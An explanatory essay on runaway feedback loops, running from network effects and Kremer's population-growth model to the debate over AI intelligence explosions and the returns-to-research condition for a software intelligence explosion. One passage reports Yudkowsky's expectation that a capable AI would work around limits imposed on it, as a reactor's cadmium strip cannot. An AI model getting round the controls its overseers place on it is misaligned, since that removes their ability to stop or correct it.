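A converter can keep one standard from taking the whole market by letting users of one product benefit from the other's network. Katz and Shapiro mention a program from the 1960s that let Honeywell's computers run software written for IBM's. In the urn model with p = 2, suppose a converter makes each of a rival's users count half as much as one of a product's own. If the leader has 60 per cent of the market, its chance of getting the next buyer falls from 69 to 57 per cent. This is below its current share, so its lead tends to shrink.

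In this version of the model, equal shares are stable whenever a rival's user counts for more than a third as much as one's own. With a weaker converter, such that a rival's user counts for only a fifth as much, one product pulls ahead but settles at about 93 per cent of the market instead of 100.

A large firm may therefore try to block a converter, while a small rival has good reason to build one. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour policies that encourage compatibility. Katz and Shapiro are more cautious because some of the small firm's gain is revenue taken from the large one, so the small firm may build a converter that costs more than it is worth to society.

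Tipping is also less likely when people can use several products at once. Someone can keep three messaging apps on a phone and use whichever one a friend prefers. They can add a new app without giving up the old one, so a small app can survive if it is useful for something. Using two formats was harder with video recorders, because few households wanted to pay for two machines.

Differences in taste also help smaller products. In Arthur's model, everyone eventually follows the leader because each new user adds as much value as the last, so the network effect comes to outweigh any preference. If the benefit levels off, people with strong preferences may never switch. In the urn model with p = 2, suppose half the buyers ignore popularity and divide equally between the two products. A leader with 60 per cent of the market then gets slightly less than 60 per cent of new buyers, so its share no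 longer grows.

Even when a market tips, a standard's share cannot pass 100 per cent. VHS had almost reached that limit by 1988, when it made up 99.7 per cent of combined VHS and Beta production. Taking Beta's last few buyers would then have added almost nothing to sales, so VHS makers could sell many more machines only if the whole market grew.

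## Has human economic growth been a runaway process?

A slow feedback loop may lie behind the long history of human economic growth. More people find more ideas, the ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who find still more ideas. If the loop is strong enough, growth should speed up as the population rises. Growth did speed up over the long run until the 1960s, but economists still disagree about whether it followed one smooth curve or moved in a few large jumps.

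### From people to ideas and back

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop and tests the model against a million years of population estimates. The model relies on the fact that an idea, such as a better plough, takes the same effort to invent whether a hundred people use it or a million. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer assumed that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.

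The other half of the loop comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until the food supply limits it. Because land is limited, each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. Better technology makes people richer for a while, but then the population grows until income falls back to its old level. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, population rises with the cube of technology, so technology that is 10 per cent better supports about 33 per cent more people.

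Let N be the population, A the level of technology and g the inventiveness of each person. The two halves are

growth rate of A = g·N

growth rate of N = 3 × growth rate of A = 3·g·N

The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so dN/dt is proportional to N². This is the growth equation with p = 2, in which N reaches infinity at a finite date. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, N would grow only exponentially.

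### A million years of estimates

Kremer took most of his figures from a historical atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and added older estimates from archaeology and newer ones from the United Nations. The table gives some of them.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth over the following period (per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
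| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Across 37 such periods, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. When Kremer estimated the exponent p instead of assuming it, four versions of the calculation gave values between 1.9 and 2.4, though he advised treating these results with caution.

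Random errors in the old figures would tend to hide this pattern. If a historian underestimates the population in one year, growth after that year looks faster than it was, so a low population seems to go with rapid growth.

### Regions cut off from one another

Many things besides population have increased over history, so a single data series for the whole world can't show that larger populations caused faster technological progress. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

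| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24.

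But four regions are a small sample, and the Old World may have had other advantages, such as better plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicted population densities poorly, so the test supports the direction of the effect better than its size. For the Old World to reach its actual density by 1500, Kremer had to assume that each person was about six times as inventive as his regressions suggested, and even then the model gave the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density.

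Small populations could also lose techniques. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. On nearby Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. A group that forgets techniques faster than it invents them can die out, as a sparse animal population can under the Allee effect.

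### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had noticed the accelerating growth long before Kremer, and extended it into the future. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that animals mostly compete with one another as they become more crowded, whereas people can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

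N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This corresponds to p = 2.01. Because the power in the formula is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves. The remaining time runs out at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and N becomes infinite.

The curve differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

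The next table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and, for later years, with US Census Bureau figures from Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.0 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.2 |

The formula gives an infinite world population for 13 November 2026. The United Nations estimates about 8.3 billion for that year, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

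For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the forecast. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found it still ahead in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind in about 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at about 2 per cent a year. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The formula required growth of 2.1 per cent by 1980, 2.7 per cent by 1990 and 8 per cent by 2015, so anyone checking the growth rate could have seen the break by about 1980, more than a decade before the population fell behind the forecast.

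The three engineers probably did not believe that the population would become infinite. The date they gave, 13 November 2026, was von Foerster's 115th birthday, as news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* points out. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population that would hold it steady by reducing families to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that critics who treat the paper as a failed prediction overlook this proposal. Still, the engineers defended their calculations and conclusions when mathematicians and demographers attacked the work as absurd, and textbooks cited the equation at face value into the 1980s. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut the engineers had asked for.

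### How the loop broke

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, growth eventually breaks the feedback loop between population and technology. A population can grow only so fast, however good its technology. While technology improved slowly, population kept up and income stayed near its old level. As the number of inventors rose, technology improved faster, and population needed slightly higher incomes to grow fast enough to keep up. Eventually technology improved faster than population could grow, and incomes rose a great deal.

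People with higher incomes then had fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons economists have proposed, including more education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Better technology now mostly makes people richer instead of more numerous, so the link from technology back to population has largely disappeared.

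The demographer Dalkhat Ediev of IIASA gives a somewhat different account in news.at's article. He thinks the 1960 curve fits the data from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century extraordinarily well, but mainly because death rates were falling, especially among children. Once few children died, falling death rates could no longer speed up growth, and the biological limit on how many children a woman can have would have ended the acceleration anyway. Better technology can lower death rates, so the two accounts are compatible. But if Ediev is right, part of the acceleration came from a change that could happen only once, and extending the curve was a mistake even before fertility fell.

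Fertility has fallen from about four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, dpa-AFX reports, and the United Nations expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The US Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, whose estimate appears in RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), think fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026 and the population could peak at only about 9 billion, around 2056.

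### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple model has trouble with the twentieth century even apart from falling birth rates. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, more researchers should mean faster growth. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while growth had not sped up at all. He proposed a more general equation:

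dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers.
- δ sets how productive researchers are overall.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.
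- β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, also known as the fishing-out effect. At β = 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

Kremer's simple model is the case with λ = 1 and β = 0, where everybody counts as a researcher.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is below 1, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. For growth to stay steady, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty:

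growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. Technology then grows by 2 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls to 1 per cent a year after 25 years and to 0.5 per cent after 75.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which compares research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace.

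Research effort is difficult to measure across a whole economy, and growth statistics miss some of the benefits of research. But the finding for chips doesn't depend on those statistics, because the output is easy to count. The finding also explains how economic growth can look steady for a century without sustaining itself. The steady growth came from a rising number of researchers, which rose because populations grew, people spent longer in school and more countries took part in research. The share of people who do research can still rise, but not past 100 per cent. If β is above zero and the population stops growing, Jones's equation implies that economic growth must eventually slow.

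Harder ideas would not have been enough to prevent a runaway in the past, however. When better technology supports more people, and more people means more researchers, technology raises L. Combining Jones's equation with Malthus's half of the loop, again with land at a third of output, gives a growth exponent for population of

p = 1 + λ − β/3

With λ = 1 and β = 2, p is about 1.33, so growth is singular, even though it would slow down if the number of researchers were fixed.

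Kremer looked for one pair of values that would fit both the distant past and the modern period, assuming that technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent. He got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of people more than doubles their discoveries, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. This is possible because people in large groups can specialise and learn from each other. The result could also mean that no single pair of values describes both periods.

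### One curve or several?

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to fit a single curve to the history of economic growth. Roodman built random shocks into the growth equation, so that a bad century changes the starting point for the next one, whereas earlier fits treated wars, plagues and lucky decades as errors around a smooth line. He fitted the model to estimates of the world's total economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and acknowledged that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model implied.

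Hanson (2000) reads the same history as a series of exponential growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at a regular pace, about every 900 years under farming. The growth rate jumps when a new mode takes over. On this view, the long-run acceleration comes from these two jumps, and growth need not speed up between them.

Kremer's own figures for the farming era look more like Hanson's description. From 4000 BC to AD 800, the population rose from 7 million to 220 million, so under Kremer's rule its growth rate should have risen about thirtyfold. But in his table, growth was 0.07 per cent a year at the start and 0.09 per cent at the end. On average, the population doubled about every 970 years.

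The fitted rule of 0.52 percentage points per billion people is even less accurate as a year-by-year description. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, it predicts about 5 million by AD 1, when Kremer's table lists 170 million. Starting from 170 million in AD 1, it predicts an infinite population around 1120, when the real population was a little over 300 million. The regression still fits well because ancient growth rates were so close to zero that even a 90 per cent error in one of them is tiny compared with modern growth of 1 or 2 per cent.

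Kremer has answers to some of this. He attributes several of the pauses to disasters such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and suggests that people settling new land may have raised population growth before 200 BC. He also found that population and its growth rate rose together in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before the Industrial Revolution affected either country. Population growth did speed up over long stretches, from an average of less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600.

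Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support the smooth curve, and that the apparent law depends heavily on the jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution. The estimates also have fewer independent sources than they seem to. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for his estimates before 1500. De Long (1998) based his series for world output on Kremer's population figures, which come largely from the same atlas. Hanson explains that, for years without income data, De Long inferred income from population growth, using a relation that held between about 1850 and 1950.

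The ancient output figures in that series are therefore mostly population estimates in another form, and Hanson fitted his growth modes to them. A better statistical method can't solve this problem, because the competing curves are based on largely the same guesses. New archaeological evidence on how fast early farming populations grew would be more useful than fitting another curve.

The loop between people and ideas could have operated under either reading. Kremer himself suggests that the Industrial Revolution may have made each person more inventive, or opened up a group of related inventions that each made the others easier to invent. Either change would make growth jump without ending the loop.

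The two readings differ more in what they imply about the future. If growth follows a single curve, its rate should rise with the size of the economy, so the slowdown since the 1960s counts against this reading unless something makes the rate rise with size again. If growth comes in separate modes, steady growth could continue for a long time and then give way to a much faster mode. Hanson found that each mode had grown about a hundred times faster than the one before, and thought this weakly suggested that another might begin within a century. But he had only two transitions to go on, too few to estimate when a third would come.

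## Why are the outcomes of feedback so often extreme?

Neutrons, peacocks, video recorders and farmers have little in common, but the same few properties describe how their feedback loops behave.

| Case | What grows | What sets the loop's strength | Time per round | Ceiling | What ended the runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Number of neutrons | Share of neutrons that split another nucleus | About 0.05 seconds in Chicago Pile-1 | Heat and radiation the reactor can withstand | Operators and safety rods |
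| Mate choice | Ornament and preference | Genetic link between the two, against the ornament's harm to survival | One animal generation | An ornament so harmful that deaths cancel the extra matings | In theory, those deaths or a shortage of genetic variation |
| Technical standards | Share of a market | Value of other users, against differences in taste and price | Months to years | 100 per cent of buyers | The rival had almost no buyers left to lose |
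| Human economic growth | Population and technology | Inventions per person, against the difficulty of new ideas | Decades or more | How fast a population can grow | Richer families had fewer children |

A round of feedback takes more than ten billion times as long in the last loop as in the first. Yet all four loops can move a system very far from where it started, and there is a general argument for expecting this.

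### Why a moderate pace looks unlikely

Outcomes change sharply where the loop gain, g, passes 1. After 50 rounds, a push shrinks to half a per cent of its original size if g is 0.9, but grows 117-fold if g is 1.1. In most processes, nothing in particular keeps g at exactly 1. If loop gains were spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 95.4 per cent of them would make the push more than ten times smaller or larger after 50 rounds, and more than 99.5 per cent would do so after 500.

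The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, applied similar reasoning to an AI that rewrites its own program. He started from the difference between spending a return and reinvesting it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and plans to spend the $500 it pays each year. Over 30 years the friend will receive $15,000. Reinvesting the payments at the same rate would earn about $33,000.

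Yudkowsky thought human researchers were like the friend, because their discoveries improve computers but not their own brains. An AI that made itself better at research would be reinvesting. Computers were already improving exponentially with humans doing the research, so he thought it would be odd if they stayed on the same curve once computers did it. A moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He expected the improvements either to peter out or to produce a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to far above human ability.

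One reader objected that Yudkowsky could hardly know a moderate takeoff was unlikely, since he had also called the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate. Yudkowsky replied that we can estimate how small a target is without predicting the path of the asteroid that might hit it. He said human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales, just as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe.

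The same reader pointed out that AI starts out tied to human timescales, because people do the early work of improving it and make the parts it runs on. This is a good objection to treating the pace as a random draw in the early years, but it is weaker later if AI takes over that work.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out the possibilities in more detail. In an "intelligence fizzle", g is below 1. Suppose an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then produce a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work raises the gain to 6.915, and the next round raises it by less than 0.00001.

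In an "intelligence combustion", g is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", g is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because the AI can improve its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion was the most likely outcome. He expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through, with only a narrow range of cases in between. In those cases, the AI would progress slowly, and that progress would move it towards the breakthrough. As evidence that returns need not fall steeply, he noted that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

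He also warned against choosing a growth curve arbitrarily. Chess ratings, chip speeds and scientific output have followed different curves for different reasons, and he saw no single law behind them. The warning applies to the even spread of loop gains above, which shows how narrow the middle is but not how many real loops lie in it. Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, made the weaker claim that scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff cover a comparatively small but "non-negligible" range.

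### Steady growth can correct itself

Modern economies have grown steadily even though nobody adjusted the growth exponent, p, to exactly 1. In the earlier example of Jones's equation, a growing number of researchers offset the rising difficulty of new ideas, and technology grew by 2 per cent a year. Growth tends to return to that rate. If technology improves by 3 per cent a year, difficulty rises faster than the number of researchers and progress slows. At 1 per cent the reverse happens, and progress speeds up.

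If ideas got harder to find twice as quickly, progress would settle at 1 per cent a year. So when an outside input grows, progress can be steady under a wide range of conditions instead of a very narrow one.

The balance fails when technology supplies its own researchers. In the Malthusian version of the same equation, where better technology feeds more people, p is about 1.33 and growth runs away. Yudkowsky allowed for this difference. He thought moderate growth was much less surprising when the minds doing the research stay the same. The steady growth of the last century is therefore weak evidence against him, and his argument covers only loops that produce their own main input.

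### Loops weaken or strengthen as they run

Many systems end up at the threshold because their own growth takes them there. The howl of a public address system settles at a loop gain of exactly 1, and an epidemic's reproduction number often falls towards 1. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly points out that a program running at 25 per cent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice.

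The size of the outcome then depends on how quickly the loop weakens. Suppose g starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.05 each round. The returning push grows about 11-fold before g reaches 1, and then it shrinks. If g falls by 0.01 each round instead, the push grows about 61,000-fold. Intermediate rates give every size in between, so moderate outcomes don't require a coincidence.

A feedback loop can also become stronger. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it acquired thousands of times more computing power, each improvement would do more to produce the next, much as adding uranium can take a nuclear pile past its critical point.

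### How sharp is the threshold?

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of the equation dA/dt = k·A^p because it requires p to be exactly 1. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this claim depends mostly on the choice of equation. If growth might follow another function, such as A·log(A), the region between exponential growth and singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, is wider than it looks. A minimum time for each round of improvement widens that region further.

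Even with the standard equation, crossing the threshold makes little difference over short periods. The table shows how many times larger a system becomes if it initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| After 90 years | 613 | 8,100 | 10 billion |

Over the first 20 years, all three systems grow at a similar pace. The huge differences come later, and only if the same equation still holds. Some systems neither peter out nor explode. The one with p = 0.9 is still growing by about 5 per cent a year after 90 years.

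Such schematic equations show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, so one participant in the LessWrong discussion goes too far in objecting that people use them as if they meant anything. But the equations can't show that moderate growth is improbable unless we also know how likely each equation and exponent is.

A steady growth rate can be extreme too. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as before, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress. The shape of the curve doesn't change, but society has a tenth of the time to respond.

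### The loops nobody remembers

People are more likely to remember the feedback loops that ran away than the ones that didn't. An electronics textbook explains why a loudspeaker howls, but doesn't mention the thousands of halls with some positive feedback and no howl. If one loop in a hundred runs away, and people remember 90 per cent of the runaways but only 1 per cent of the others, almost half the loops they remember will be runaways.

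The same bias may affect who writes about AI. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the intelligence fizzle seriously and at length, and he suggested that people who expect nothing interesting to happen see no reason to write a paper about it.

This selection effect makes a list of famous runaways nearly useless for estimating how often feedback runs away. To estimate that, someone would have to choose a set of feedback loops before knowing how they turned out. The selection effect doesn't weaken the mathematical argument, which doesn't rely on counting examples.

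### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson came closer to such a count in his debate with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. He pointed out that tools often help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He thought no more than three in all of history had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

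Hanson's main example of a feedback loop that died out was the work of Douglas Engelbart's research team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

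Yudkowsky answered that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson saw no reason to expect AI systems to build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do. Engelbart's story can't settle this, since even a strong feedback loop stops when the money runs out. But a team whose tools had made it many times more productive would presumably have found funding more easily.

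The two also disagreed about whether a feedback loop would stay inside one project. Knowledge spreads from one economy to another. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of China, whose economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year while Australia's grew by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees could not import the genes that made early humans more intelligent, so they fell further behind.

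When discoveries leak between laboratories, the whole system can run away even if no laboratory could do so alone. Suppose ten laboratories share everything, and each discovery leads on average to 0.12 further discoveries in every laboratory. An isolated laboratory has a loop gain of 0.12, so its progress soon dies out, but the ten together have a loop gain of 1.2, which is enough to run away. Hanson expected AI progress to look more like the ten laboratories, while Yudkowsky leaned towards a single project pulling ahead because he expected very large returns to self-improvement.

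In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, however, Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. He based this on a comparison with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of these debates, instead describes his view as a gradual revolution over decades or centuries.

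Hanson based this forecast on the outside view, which predicts a new event from the record of similar ones. Yudkowsky complained that everyone chose a different set of similar events. Hanson compared AI with farming, the futurist Ray Kurzweil with the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online critic with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky preferred to model the causes. If Fermi had assumed that the neutron count would keep behaving as before, he might have added uranium until prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction. With a loop gain of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

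Hanson replied that new theories are very easy to invent, so we should test them on familiar matters before applying them to distant ones. The nuclear example also supports him. Fermi could rely on a causal model because physicists had already measured how neutrons behave, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood the improvement of intelligence nearly as well.

### Does slightly slower change come first?

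In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI progress would probably speed up without a sudden jump. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If an extremely capable AI would transform the economy, a slightly less capable one would already have transformed it almost as much.

Christiano calls this outcome "slow takeoff", a name that can mislead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defines it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years would still be much faster than growth in 2013, when Yudkowsky was writing and the world economy took about 15 years to double.

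Even growth towards infinity can meet this definition. At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling, then a one-year doubling, and the model reaches infinity eight years after the four-year doubling began. Smooth growth from today's pace meets the definition for any p up to 3, where each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last. Christiano's argument is therefore about how much warning people would get, which could be only a few years.

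History gives his view some support. In a study for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied a scaled-up version of the test to estimates of past world output. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. It had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, however, so this case narrowly fails to count as an exception. The estimates are too rough for so narrow a result to be strong evidence.

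Christiano's argument is weakest near a threshold, where a slightly worse version of a system can behave very differently. For example, a reactor just past prompt critical leaves its operators no time to respond. The neutron count in Chicago Pile-1 rose with each layer, which gave early warning, but only to people who knew what to measure. Yudkowsky saw a hint of such a threshold in the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains have similar anatomy but very different effects on the world. He called it only a light suggestion, since millions of years of gradual change separate the two species. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to the summary of these debates.

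### How far the comparisons reach

The four cases are a better guide to runaway growth than to self-improvement. Chain reactions amplify a number, mate choice amplifies a trait, and competition between standards amplifies a market share, but none of these processes makes anyone better at making improvements.

Human technology is the only one of the four that does. Writing, printing and computers all helped people find further ideas. But this precedent is incomplete too, as Yudkowsky stressed, because people made all their inventions with brains of essentially the same design. They could use better tools and work in larger groups, but they could not use their discoveries to build a better brain. The human loop also depended on population growth, whereas adding AI workers requires chips and electricity.

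The comparison with a nuclear reactor is also imperfect because people and companies can work around limits. A cadmium strip slows a reactor for as long as it stays in place, but when people or companies run short of one resource, they look for a substitute. Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to do the same. A limit that would reliably stop a physical chain reaction may therefore only redirect a feedback loop that depends on intelligent decisions.

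## What must be true for AI to sustain its own acceleration?

The argument that AI could improve itself faster and faster dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

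The conclusion also depends on the size of the improvements. Each machine might build a better one, as Good assumed, but if the improvements kept shrinking, progress would level off, as it did for the research group whose discoveries were each worth half as much as the last.

The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so the improvements don't shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers thought doubting this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, but none of the replies to his paper in a journal symposium concentrated on it.

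The mathematician John von Neumann considered both possibilities in the late 1940s. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his view that machines below a "critical size" could build only simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". Von Neumann never defined this size precisely, but economists now work with a threshold they can at least define explicitly.

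### Why full automation is not enough

Suppose an AI company replaces its 1,000 researchers with 1,000 AI researchers of the same ability and cost, and nothing else changes. Progress continues as before. If ideas get harder to find, it slows, just as it would with a fixed human staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the assumption that fully automating AI research is sufficient for an explosion.

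Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computer chips. For that to happen, the discoveries AI systems make must increase the amount or quality of research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

More efficient software can do this because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes the amount of AI research labour as

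L = C·A

where C is the computing power available for research and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much AI work each unit of computing power can do. Doubling A has the same effect on L as doubling the number of chips. Putting this into Jones's equation for the growth of technology gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of chips is fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, and what remains is the growth equation with

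p = 1 + λ − β

The percentage growth rate rises with A when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, so the condition is r > 1. Eth and Davidson analysed this case in 2025. When the acceleration comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

The condition given in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is that doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

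### One example above the threshold and one below

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who together do only about 1.52 times as much useful work because they duplicate some of each other's efforts.

If β is 0.4, the next doubling requires about 1.32 times as much work. Labour grows by more than that, so progress speeds up by 15 per cent. If β is 0.8, the next doubling requires 1.74 times as much work, and progress slows by 13 per cent.

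| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Months taken at r = 1.5 | Months taken at r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 4 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 8 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 32 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 3.4 | 41.8 |

At r = 1.5, efficiency grows about a thousandfold in 5.8 years, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. At r = 0.75, the same gain takes about 20 years. AI does all the research in both cases.

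Full automation isn't necessary either. Suppose humans and AI systems can do the same research tasks and the number of humans stays fixed. If AI supplies a tenth of the research labour, doubling A raises total labour by only a tenth. The feedback through AI labour is λ multiplied by AI's share of the labour, so progress accelerates once that share is above β/λ, or 1/r. AI therefore has to supply more than two-thirds of the labour if r is 1.5, and more than 100 per cent, which is impossible, if r is 0.75.

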